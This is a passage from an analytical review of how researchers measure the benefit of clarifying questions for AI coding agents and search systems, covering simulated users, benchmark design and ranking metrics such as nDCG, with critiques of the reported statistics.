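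*ClarifyGPT* (2023), an early coding study, found that both human and simulated feedback improved the programs. With simulated feedback, GPT-4's average pass@1 over four benchmarks rose from 68.02% to 75.75%. The researchers admit that some simulated replies may not have matched what users wanted, but they consider the method reliable because the gains were consistent. The results are good evidence that asking questions helped, but much weaker evidence of how much it would help with real users.

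*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), the largest comparison here, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less often when something went wrong, and behaved more alike than people do. If a simulated user supplies the missing details in its first message, clarifying questions have less left to find, so the test could understate the value of asking. Simulated users' cooperativeness could also make the questions the agent does ask look better than they are, so the net effect is hard to predict.

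Changing the simulated user can also affect success more than many clarification methods do. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate on online retail tasks differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the customer. For comparison, letting agents ask a user questions added 6 points on average on LHAW's software issues.

A change that affected every asker equally would leave their ranking intact. There is less evidence about rankings, but they can also be distorted. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, and none of the three existing test suites for simulated users detected the favouritism. The bias was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often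 rankings change by accident, but it does show that passing such a suite doesn't guarantee reliable rankings. It would be safer to repeat a comparison with simulated users from at least two model families and to try a small sample of the tasks with people.

### Who decides whether the result is good

Tests are the most dependable way to judge a program, but they check only what their writers thought of. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) studies descriptions of research ideas that leave out details needed to implement them. Supplying the missing details raised the share of programs passing every test from 45% to 85%. But the researchers warn that a program can pass without using the intended method.

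Where no test exists, an experimenter might ask the simulated user whether it is satisfied. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compared such verdicts with those of people who judged the same conversations. The verdicts agreed in 72 of 89 cases, or 81%. A simulated user that accepted every answer would have agreed slightly more often, because the people were satisfied in 74 cases. People agreed with only 8 of the simulated user's 18 rejections. But the people weren't necessarily right, because six of the rejected answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with a condition the simulated user was checking.

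People may overlook even more when the assistant has asked them questions first. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., November 2026) reports an experiment with 180 participants, half of whom answered two clarifying questions before each response. All participants considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each decision had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with a preference left to the participant. For the smart lock, for example, installation had to happen within a week, but participants could prefer to install it themselves or have someone do it. The clarifying questions covered only the preferences.

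The researchers prepared the responses in advance. Each participant received one response that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. A faulty response might meet the requirement for a self-installed lock but recommend one that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault by comparing the response with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

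| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses whose fault the participant reported | 38% | 30% |

The first four differences were statistically significant, but the difference in reported faults was not (p = 0.14). Participants who had answered questions also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although their trust in the assistant was not measurably higher. They accepted 60% of the responses when the fault lay in a part they had answered a question about, and 43% when it lay elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the decision feel settled. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the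 possibility that a response matching the participant's stated preference looks right at a glance.

Anyone who measured success by acceptance would have credited the questions with a 14-point gain, even though two thirds of the responses in both groups broke a requirement. Part of that gain may be justified, because participants who answered questions got more of what they preferred, while the others got an option chosen at random. But a lock that breaks a requirement, for example by arriving a week late, is still wrong. Nobody in the study had to live with the choice, and people might check more carefully when buying a real lock.

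## Coding tasks: tests passed after clarification

Programming suits this kind of measurement because a computer can check the result without looking at the question. In Ambig-SWE, the agent tries to fix an issue in a copy of a software project. A script then applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy and runs the tests for that issue. A clumsy question and an elegant one get the same score if the programs they lead to behave the same way, and a question no annotator thought of gets full credit if its answer leads to a working fix. Test suites can be flawed, but their mistakes don't depend on how sensible a question sounds. The check is also easy to repeat, so researchers can run hundreds of tasks in several conditions.

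### Six models on 500 software issues

Ambig-SWE uses all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which are real bugs and feature requests from 12 Python projects. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran six models in the hidden, clarified and full conditions. In the clarified condition, GPT-4o played the user and the prompt limited the agent to three exchanges.

All six models resolved more issues with answers than without, and still more with the full request. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the same issues in two conditions. When each outcome is a pass or a fail, the test ignores issues whose outcome stayed the same and shows whether significantly more of the others improved than got worse. The evidence of improvement from hidden to clarified was weakest for Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B, both with p = 0.0023. From clarified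 to full, it was weakest for Claude Sonnet 4, with p = 0.000009.

A statistically significant gain can still be small. Llama resolved only about 5% of issues even with answers, so it can't have gained more than about 5 points. The p-value published for Sonnet 4's gain, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, also looks wrong. Sonnet 4 attempted only 100 issues in the hidden condition because its long searches were expensive. To get such a small p-value from 100 issues, it would have to have failed without answers on almost every issue it solved with them. That would be a relative gain far above 74%, the largest the paper reports for any model. Sonnet 4 probably did benefit from the answers, but this p-value is poor evidence of it.

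The next table shows the agents' resolve rates in the clarified condition, split by whether they obtained the locations of the files to change. The last column averages the two rates, weighted by how often each case occurred.

| Model | Questions asked | Obtained file locations | Resolved without locations | Resolved with locations | Resolved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.03 | 12.2% | 60.8% | 67.2% | 61.6% |
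| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.02 | 18.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.80 | 9.0% | 37.9% | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.49 | 24.7% | 24.8% | 36.9% | 27.8% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 4.57 | 30.7% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.61 | 30.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 39.6% for Sonnet 3.5 and 26.8% for Haiku, which are close to the table's figures. But its figures of 46% for Qwen 3 Coder and 41.8% for Sonnet 4 disagree with the table and reverse the order of the two models. The table's figure for Sonnet 4 is more believable. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that the model's "relative performance" was 89%. If that means 89% of its score with the full request, the table's 61.6% with answers implies a full-request score of about 69%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent designs, lists a similar 70.4% for the same model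 on the original issues with OpenHands, the agent software used in Ambig-SWE.

The same method can settle whether the paper's 80% figure for Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku is a share of the full score or of the gap. Sonnet 3.5 resolved 39.6% with answers. Since no model gained more than 74% over its hidden score, its own hidden score was at least 39.6 / 1.74 = 22.8%. The two readings then imply different full scores:

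share of the full score: full = 39.6 / 0.80 = 49.5%

share of the gap: full ≤ 22.8 + (39.6 − 22.8) / 0.80 = 43.8%

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists 53.0% for Sonnet 3.5 with OpenHands. The setups weren't identical, but 49.5% is much closer to that figure, so the 80% is almost certainly a share of the full score. If so, asking questions recovered at most 63% of the gap (16.8 / 26.7).

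### Answers an agent could have found itself

File locations are unusual to ask for because the agent can find them by searching the project, so getting them should save effort more than it adds knowledge. Five of the six models resolved more issues when they had the locations, though the figures may be biased because each model chose when to ask.

Qwen 3 Coder is the exception. Vijayvargiya and colleagues read the records of its work and found that it got the file locations from the user, then searched the code until it found the same files again. They conclude that the model follows a fixed routine for this kind of task and doesn't easily change it in response to an answer. The records are good evidence of the repeated search, but the 3-point drop in the model's resolve rate is weak evidence that the locations did harm, because it rests on roughly 90 issues and has a standard error of about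 6 points. The model took about 65 steps per issue whether or not it could ask questions, so the answers didn't make it noticeably more efficient.

The researchers also estimated how much the agents learned. They used a model to turn the shortened issue into a list of numbers representing its meaning, with and without what the agent had learned, and measured the distance between the two lists. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku had almost the same distance (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet resolved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. The measure is crude, since it treats an important error message and an irrelevant detail alike. Still, the result suggests that comparing two models' questions by their final resolve rates can be misleading, because Sonnet is the better programmer and its programs would probably pass more tests even if both models asked identical questions.

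These results come from agents that were required to ask questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave each agent either the full or the shortened issue and let it choose whether to ask. With the most strongly worded encouragement, Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 18% of the shortened issues and asked needlessly on 3% of the full ones. Llama asked on 93% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strong the encouragement. An agent that never asks has a clarification gain of zero in ordinary use, even if it asks excellent questions when required to.

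### Better questions, worse programs

In ClarifyCodeBench, the model chooses at each turn whether to ask one question or write the program, for up to six rounds. Of the 419 tasks, 199 have one detail removed, 169 have two and 51 have three. GPT-4o judges each question three times against the annotators' key questions, and the majority result counts. If the question matches none of them, the model is told that there is no ambiguity on that point.

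Fang and colleagues score the questions with the turn-discounted key question rate, or TKQR. It adapts nDCG, the score for ranked search results, to a sequence of questions:

TKQR = [ Σᵢ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σⱼ 1 / log₂(j + 1) ]

In the upper sum, *i* runs over the *n* turns in which the model asks a question, and *hᵢ* is 1 if question *i* matches a key question that the model hasn't already asked, and 0 otherwise. In the lower sum, *j* runs from 1 to the smaller of *n* and *K*, the number of key questions for the task. The lower sum is the score a perfect asker would get.

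On a task with two key questions, a model that asks one of them, then something irrelevant, and then stops gets a TKQR of 1 / (1 + 0.631) = 0.61. In the reverse order it gets 0.631 / 1.631 = 0.39, because the useful question came later. A model that asks one key question and stops immediately gets 1 / 1 = 1, although it never learned the second detail, so TKQR alone doesn't measure how much of the missing information a model obtained. Fang and colleagues use a separate score, optimal round adherence, to penalise stopping too early or too late.

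| Model | TKQR | Questions per task | pass@1, able to ask | pass@1, full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 0.21 | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 0.12 | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
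| Qwen3-235B | 0.07 | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |

GPT-4o's question score is almost twice that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude passes the tests on 38.2% of tasks and GPT-4o on 27.2%. The likely reason is that Claude rarely asked questions. It asked 0.29 per task (third column), while the tasks have 1.65 key questions on average, so on most tasks it wrote a program from the incomplete request. Its 38.2% mainly reflects how well it programs and guesses. The order of the models by pass@1 when they can ask is nearly their order with the full request, and much less like their order by TKQR.

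The last column needs some caution because subtracting one column from the other may compare different sets of tasks. A score of 50.0% is impossible with 419 tasks, since 209 passes make 49.9% and 210 make 50.1%. All the full scores are multiples of 1.25% after rounding, as they would be if they came from 80 tasks.

This also affects the results for thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it replies. Fang and colleagues conclude that thinking helps models write code from complete requests more than it helps them clarify incomplete ones. For Claude, thinking raised the full score from 48.8% to 50.0%, which would be one more task out of 80. With the incomplete requests, pass@1 fell from 38.2% to 34.3%, or about 16 tasks out of 419. Claude's TKQR stayed at 0.12 and it asked slightly fewer questions, so a change in question quality can't explain much of that fall. Chance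 could account for some of it. The researchers also allowed 8,192 tokens (pieces of text) of output with thinking and 1,024 without, so thinking wasn't the only difference between the two runs.

Not every failure on an incomplete request comes from the missing detail, either. One task is to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The annotators removed the example in which ABC becomes ABCBA, and the model wrote a program that turns ABC into ABCCBA. Fang and colleagues present this as an error caused by the missing example, but the request still included the word "shortest". The example might have prevented the mistake, but asking what "shortest" means would not have given the model any new information.

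*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), which introduces the benchmark ReqClarifyBench, reports an even larger mismatch between how well models' questions scored and the results they led to. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had models question a simulated user and then write a requirements document, which details what the software should do. They counted the share of questions that brought out at least one real requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share, 33%, and GPT-5.6 Sol the lowest, 20%. They then scored each requirement as 1 if the finished document covered it, 0 if it left it out and −1 if it contradicted it. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's documents scored 0.727 and Gemini's 0.357.

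Chen and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.6 Sol's greater skill in combining what it learned. Its persistence may also be part of the explanation. With users who described their wishes vaguely, GPT-5.6 Sol typically continued for 14 or 15 rounds, while Gemini stopped after two or three. A model that persists with a difficult user will ask many questions that lead nowhere, which lowers its share of useful questions, but it can still ask more useful questions in total.

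### What else changed besides the answers

Better questions may be only part of the reason a system's test score rises. *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) uses an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified and has one agent spot missing information while another edits the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement resolved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. If both percentages refer to 500 issues, the difference is 41 issues.

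This is good evidence that the two-agent system works better as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the questions contributed. A second agent can help in other ways, such as by examining the issue more carefully before anyone edits a file. Changing the software around a model can have an effect this large even when there is no user to ask. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 64.9% to 72.7% on the original, complete issues, depending on the agent software. *Ask or Assume* also found that the two-agent system asked less on simple issues and more on complex ones. That is consistent with the questions being responsible for the improvement, but an agent could ask at the right moments and still gain most of its points in other ways. The CONTRA paper, which compares CONTRA with *Ask or Assume* on ClarifyCodeBench, reports that the latter often misses necessary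 questions.

Two further runs would help. The first would give both systems the complete issues. If the two-agent system still led by 8 points, little of its advantage would come from clarification. The second would keep the two agents and the incomplete issues but add the "I don't know" control.

ReqClarifyBench has a control of this kind. Its 341 tasks ask for whole games, small apps and websites, and the opening request averages only 13 tokens, while the full requirements contain 193 separate items. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, write the software from three different inputs:

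1. the short request by itself;
2. a requirements document that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from the request without asking anyone;
3. a requirements document that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote after questioning the simulated user.

The model writes the first document from the request alone, working out a plan and inventing the details. Any improvement at this step comes from writing things down before coding. The second document goes through the same writing step, so the remaining improvement should come from the clarification.

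| Tasks | Request alone | Document without answers | Document with answers | Gain from writing | Gain from clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 | 0.261 | 0.145 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 | 0.092 | 0.400 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 | 0.113 | 0.275 |

Without the middle column, the whole difference would seem to come from the questions. Writing a document at all accounted for nearly two thirds of the difference for games and about one fifth for small apps, and clarification accounted for the rest. The control isn't perfect, because the third input also involves up to 20 rounds of dialogue in which the model can think further about the task. Testing a document written after 20 rounds of "I don't know" answers would show how much that extra thinking matters.

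The gain from clarification is probably larger on this benchmark than it would be in practice. The simulated user answers from requirements that a language model reconstructed from the original benchmarks' materials, including test cases and grading criteria. A question can therefore reveal exactly what the grader will check, which few real users could provide. The experiment also has no score for software written from the complete requirements, so we can't tell how much of the loss from missing requirements the questions recovered.

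Chen and colleagues also used different scoring. One benchmark has a model watch recordings of the game, another collects evidence from the app as it runs in a browser, and the third has an agent try out the website. Avoiding unit tests that expect particular function names is fairer to programs with an unexpected structure. But model judges can make mistakes of their own, so the scoring loses some of the independence that makes tests attractive.

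### Gaps that appear during the work

In all these experiments, the agent has the incomplete request from the start, but programmers often discover that something is missing only after they have begun. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, puts three to five such gaps, called blockers, into each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. The blockers are missing values, ambiguous instructions or contradictory instructions. For example, one database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing without saying how short a stop must be to count.

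One experiment checked whether the agent had to start work before it could find the blockers. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the database tasks without its tools for inspecting and querying the database, though it could still ask questions. The share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A test that allows questions only at the beginning would therefore miss most of what a good asker could achieve on these tasks.

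Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if reference models passed it no more than 5% of the time without asking and at least one model came close to 90% when given all the missing information. For the software tasks, they chose SWE-Bench Pro over SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of Verified's solutions. Memorisation is also a concern for Ambig-SWE and *Ask or Assume*, since a model that has memorised the solution doesn't need the user's answer, which shrinks the measured gain from asking.

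The researchers score the questions as well as the result. **Precision** is the share of the agent's questions that address a blocker, and **recall** is the share of blockers it resolves by asking. ASK-F1 combines them:

ASK-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This kind of average stays low unless both numbers are reasonably high. An agent that resolves four of five blockers but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its ASK-F1 is therefore 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%.

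Elfeki and colleagues justify the second score by noting that an agent that makes lucky guesses passes the same tests as one that asks. This argument is sound for benchmarks in general but matters less for HiL-Bench, because they had already removed tasks that models could pass by guessing. The more serious weakness of the pass rate in HiL-Bench is that an agent can get the same score by asking four well-chosen questions or 50 indiscriminate ones, even though a person who had to answer all 50 might prefer to write the program alone.

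The next table gives the results, with pass@3 meaning the share of tasks an agent solved at least once in three attempts.

| Tasks and model | pass@3, full | pass@3, able to ask | Recall | Precision | ASK-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
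| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The pass rates are so low partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If it had an independent 35% chance of asking about each of four blockers, it would ask about all four only 1.5% of the time. Asking good questions about only three of them would not raise the pass rate, even though each question was necessary, but it would raise recall.

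On the database tasks, the models rank in the same order by ASK-F1 and by pass rate. On the software tasks, Opus 4.6 has the lowest ASK-F1 but the highest pass rate. It found nearly as many blockers as Gemini but asked far more irrelevant questions, which lowered its precision without causing any test to fail. Opus passed about 14 tasks and Gemini about eight, too small a difference to conclude that Opus is the better agent here.

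Elfeki and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward for each question that addressed a blocker, a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final bonus for the share of blockers found. The reward never depended on whether the program worked, but both ASK-F1 and the pass rate rose on tasks the model hadn't seen. This is stronger evidence that better questions caused the extra passes than any comparison between different models. However, the test used only 30 tasks of each kind, and HiL-Bench's design makes asking almost the only way to pass.

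## Search tasks: ranking quality after an answer

A user's answer can improve a search engine's ranked list without making it perfect, whereas a programming task either passes or fails. To measure the improvement, an experimenter has the search engine rank documents twice, first for the query alone (the hidden condition) and then with the question and answer added (the clarified condition). The experimenter scores both rankings and averages the difference over many users' needs.

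### One page moving up the list

The usual score is nDCG. For the top *k* results, it is

DCG@k = Σᵢ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), with *i* running from 1 to *k*

nDCG@k = DCG@k / the highest DCG@k that any order could reach

where relᵢ is the relevance of the document at rank *i*, here either 0 or 1.

Suppose a user searches "dog heat" to find out how hot weather affects dogs. The first four results are about female dogs in heat, and the only relevant page is fifth. The system asks whether the user means the weather, the user says yes, and the relevant page moves to the top.

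| Rank of the relevant page | nDCG@1 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (query alone) | 0 | 1 / log₂ 6 = 0.387 |
| 1 (after the answer) | 1 | 1 / log₂ 2 = 1 |

The gain is 0.613 in nDCG@10 and 1 in nDCG@1. If the page had moved up only to second place, nDCG@10 would have risen to 0.631 and nDCG@1 would have stayed at zero. nDCG@1 is the right metric for a voice assistant that reads out one result, while nDCG@10 is better for a results page with ten links.

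The relevance judgements must reflect this user's need. If the pages about dogs in season also counted as relevant, all five results would be relevant, both lists would score 1, and the user's answer would seem not to have helped. The experimenter therefore needs a separate set of judgements for each possible meaning of the query.

### What the best question could add

*Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) introduced Qulac, the first such collection for clarifying questions. Its 198 queries come from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, which had already divided each query into several possible needs, or facets. Each of the 762 facets has its own relevant documents. Crowd workers looked through search results and wrote questions about each query. Other workers each received a facet and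 answered a question as if that facet were what they wanted. The collection has 2,639 questions, about 13 per query, and over 10,000 answers.

To find out how much one question could help, the researchers used an oracle that tried every question for a query with its stored answer and kept the one that brought a relevant document closest to the top. nDCG@1 rose from 0.146 to 0.399, a relative increase of 173%. The size of that increase depends on the cut-off and on the low starting score. nDCG@20 rose from 0.152 to 0.227, or 49%. Unlike a real system, the oracle chose each question after seeing the result, so it benefited from any chance match between an answer's words and a relevant page.

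The researchers' own selector, NeuQS, is a neural network that scores candidate questions using the query, the conversation so far and the documents the search engine would return. Over conversations of different lengths, on queries it had not seen in training, the scores were:

| Question chosen by | nDCG@1 |
|---|---|
| No question (query alone) | 0.138 |
| Oracle picking the worst question | 0.108 |
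| NeuQS | 0.206 |
| Oracle picking the best question | 0.303 |

NeuQS therefore achieved about 41% of the possible rise.

The first relevant document moved up for 45% of facets, down for 19%, and stayed in place for 36%. This split can't be seen in an average. If each improvement raised the score by 0.20 and each loss lowered it by 0.20, the average gain would be 0.45 × 0.20 − 0.19 × 0.20 = 0.052. A system that improved 26% of facets by 0.20 and made none worse would have the same average. Most people would prefer that system, so it is worth publishing the shares of facets that improved and got worse alongside the average.

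Some losses are hard to blame on the question. One user wanted to know how to do the "sit and reach test" properly. NeuQS asked, "Do you want to know how to perform this test?" and the user replied, "Yes, I do." Anyone grading the question by reading it would give it full marks, yet the score based on the first relevant result fell by 0.75, as it would if that result dropped from first place to fourth. Aliannejadi and colleagues suggest that the exchange didn't help the search engine, which matched words, because it shared no terms with the user's need. For the query "euclid", by contrast, the question "Do you want a biography?" and a plain "Yes" produced a large improvement, probably because pages about the mathematician contain the word "biography".

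### What the ranker does with a "no"

In *Analysing the Effect of Clarifying Questions on Document Ranking in Conversational Search*, Krasakis, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2020) studied this problem on Qulac with a similar word-matching ranker. They first appended the question and answer to the query, and the rankings were poor. A question and its answer in Qulac average nearly 18 words combined, so the one-word query "dinosaur" makes up only about 5% of the combined text. They then used the method of Aliannejadi and colleagues, which scores the query and the exchange separately and combines the scores. With equal weights, "dinosaur" counts for half of the total, however long the exchange is.

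They also sorted the exchanges by the kind of answer the user gave:

| Answer | Exchanges | nDCG@20, query alone | nDCG@20, with exchange | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 364 | 0.191 | 0.206 | +7.9% |
| "Yes" and more | 1,275 | 0.162 | 0.188 | +16.0% |
| "No" only | 580 | 0.130 | 0.106 | −18.5% |
| "No" and more | 3,791 | 0.132 | 0.159 | +20.5% |
| "I don't know" | 346 | 0.162 | 0.143 | −11.7% |

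A bare "no" rules out one possibility, but this ranker adds the words of the rejected question to its search terms, so it promotes pages about what the user just said they don't want. When the user said no and then explained, the answer alone raised the score to 0.162, and including the question lowered it slightly to 0.159. With longer positive answers, neither the question nor the answer helped by itself, but together they raised the score by 16%. For example, when one system asked whether the user wanted to make a rub for pork tenderloin, the user said yes but added that they needed a recipe, so "rub" appeared only in the question and "recipe" only in the answer.

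Even with the query alone, the needs that drew a bare "yes" were easier to search for than those that drew a bare "no", scoring 0.191 against 0.130. Krasakis and colleagues think this is because the crowd workers wrote their questions after seeing the top search results, which favoured popular needs. Comparing only the final scores, 0.206 and 0.106, would attribute the whole difference to the questions, although most of that difference existed before anyone asked them.

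A bare "no" could even improve the ranking by accident. For the query "all men are created equal", the system asked whether the user wanted to learn more about Thomas Jefferson. The user, who was interested in the drafting of the Declaration of Independence, said no. The question provided almost no information about what the user wanted, but it added Jefferson's name to the search. Pages about the drafting tend to mention him, so the ranking improved considerably.

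Krasakis and colleagues then wrote simple rules for a new ranker. It uses only the answer when the user says "no" and explains, uses both question and answer after a "yes" or another informative reply, and otherwise ignores the exchange. On 40 held-out queries, the query alone scored 0.148, always adding the exchange scored 0.166, and the rules scored 0.171. The gain from asking therefore rose from 0.018 to 0.023, more than a quarter, with the same questions and answers. Because the extra gain came from the ranker, a low gain from questions that users answer with "no" may likewise only show that the ranker can't handle "no".

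A "no" can also be useful later in the conversation. Bi, Ai and Croft (2021), in *Asking Clarifying Questions Based on Negative Feedback in Conversational Search*, trained a model to choose yes/no questions that fit the query but differ from those the user has already rejected. They report better document rankings on Qulac than with earlier selectors. An experimenter who measures the ranking only after one exchange gives no credit to a question that narrows the search by getting a "no".

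### Changing the ranker changes the order

If rankers respond so differently to the same exchange, they might also disagree about which questions are best. The AGENT-CQ study tested its question sources with BM25, which matches keywords, and with a ranker built on BERT, an early language model that can also match related meanings. Siro and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Questions, with source of answers | BM25, nDCG@1 | BERT, nDCG@1 | BM25, nDCG@10 | BERT, nDCG@10 |
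|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, baseline method; simulated answers | 0.180 | 0.283 | 0.209 | 0.303 |
| Model, varied randomness; simulated answers | 0.225 | 0.312 | 0.214 | 0.301 |
| Human; human answers | 0.201 | 0.307 | 0.246 | 0.301 |
| Human; simulated answers | 0.173 | 0.267 | 0.215 | 0.277 |

BM25 and BERT give the same order at nDCG@1 but different orders at nDCG@10. At nDCG@10, human questions with human answers led under BM25 but not under BERT, where the baseline method rose from last place to a nominal first, although its margin of 0.002 is too small to matter.

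Only the three rows with simulated answers compare the questions fairly, since people and simulated users answer differently. In those rows, nDCG@10 was nearly the same for every source with BM25 (0.209 to 0.215), but about 0.025 lower for the human questions with BERT. The choice of ranker therefore determines whether the model appears to write better questions than people or equally good ones. Changing the ranker also raised nDCG@1 by about 0.09 to 0.11 for every source, roughly twice the largest difference between sources. The study lists no score for the query alone beside these figures, so they can be used to rank the sources but not to calculate the clarification gain for any of them.

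### Rewriting the query with a language model

The results described so far all date from before 2025 and are best read as history. In more recent experiments, a language model reads the whole exchange and writes a new query, which should avoid the crudest mistakes in handling the answer "no". *Clarifying Ambiguities* (Tang, Soulier and Guigue, 2025) reused the TREC queries behind Qulac. The language model Llama-3-8B asked the questions, a simulated user answered from a description of the need, and a model summarised the conversation as a new query. BM25 then retrieved 100 documents, and MonoT5, a ranker built on a language model, ranked them.

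| Questions asked | nDCG@10, lowest and highest of four prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.123 |
| 1 | 0.230–0.244 |
| 2 | 0.223–0.233 |
| 3 | 0.212–0.216 |

Asking one clarifying question nearly doubled the ranking score. Scores differed by only 0.014 across the four prompts, two of which told the model to reason about the query before writing its question, so asking a question mattered far more than how the model chose it. This may be partly because the simulated user had the full description of the need and no rule against volunteering it. A generic question would have helped test this, but the experiment didn't include one.

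More questions lowered the score. Tang and colleagues explain that these queries aren't very ambiguous, so one question is enough. That explains why the score didn't improve further, but the decline suggests that the later exchanges made the rewritten query worse. In the 2019 experiments on the same queries, rankings kept improving up to three questions. Those experiments used human answers and a different ranker, so we can't tell which change reversed the trend.

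On another collection, TREC DL Hard, more questions did help. With the best prompt, the score rose from 0.084 with no questions to 0.125, 0.184 and 0.188 after one, two and three. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the target document, counting only the top ten results. But the simulated user's "need" was the text of the target document. Each extra answer could repeat more of the document's own words, so the rise may be weak evidence that more questions help real users, who haven't read the page they are looking for.

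### When the system returns an answer instead of a list

Search agents run many searches, read the pages and write an answer, so there is no single ranked list to score with nDCG. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify-Then-Search*, count facts instead. They ran a search agent once on each of 518 complete queries, based on real ones from the Chinese search engine Baidu, and had a model extract the important facts from what it found. Each fact has a weight *w* from 1 to 3. A judge model then gives the answer to the incomplete query *s* = 1 for each fact it states fully, 0.5 for one it states without an important qualifier, and 0 for one it lacks:

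score = 100 × Σ w·s / Σ w

The score for the incomplete query alone was 19.4. With the rest of the system fixed, asking one question raised the score by 3.1 to 7.0 points, depending on which of seven models wrote the question. GPT-5.2 produced the largest gain. The 95% confidence interval for every gain was above zero, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

The size of the gain is less certain because it depends on the judge. With Baidu's model ERNIE as the judge, GPT-5.2's gain was 7.0 points. When Huang and colleagues used a GPT judge and a Claude judge instead, the gain fell by about two thirds, to 2.1 and 2.4 points respectively. All three judges still scored GPT-5.2 above ERNIE as an asker, and both above asking no question, as Huang and colleagues emphasise.

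The order of the models also changed with the number of questions. With three questions, ERNIE was first at 28.3 and GPT-5.2 had dropped to 26.3, although GPT-5.2 got at least one usable answer for 81% of queries and ERNIE for only 61%. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign that ERNIE chooses better questions over several turns. But ERNIE also simulated the user, rewrote the queries and judged the results, so its questions may simply have suited the rest of the system.

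### Right questions and progress

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a benchmark of 211 mostly Chinese search tasks. It divides each task into checkpoints, or intermediate answers, because a single score at the end of a long search can't show where the search went wrong. One task begins with a game by the studio Pathea Games that "won an award". Two of its games fit, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. If the agent asks which award the user means, the answer identifies *Sandrock*. The agent then has to find the publisher of the game that *Sandrock* follows, then an award-winning game from that publisher, which is ambiguous again, and finally a date in that game's history. An agent that guesses *Portia* at the start can continue without noticing the mistake.

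The tasks contain 463 ambiguities in all. At each checkpoint the agent can search, ask or answer, and a simulated user releases a prepared clue if the question addresses the ambiguity. Tao and colleagues measure the questions in two ways:

CE-A = checkpoints with a right question / checkpoints where the agent asked

CE-B = checkpoints with a right question that the agent then passed / checkpoints where the agent asked

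Both have the same denominator, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

CE-B / CE-A = checkpoints with a right question that the agent then passed / checkpoints with a right question

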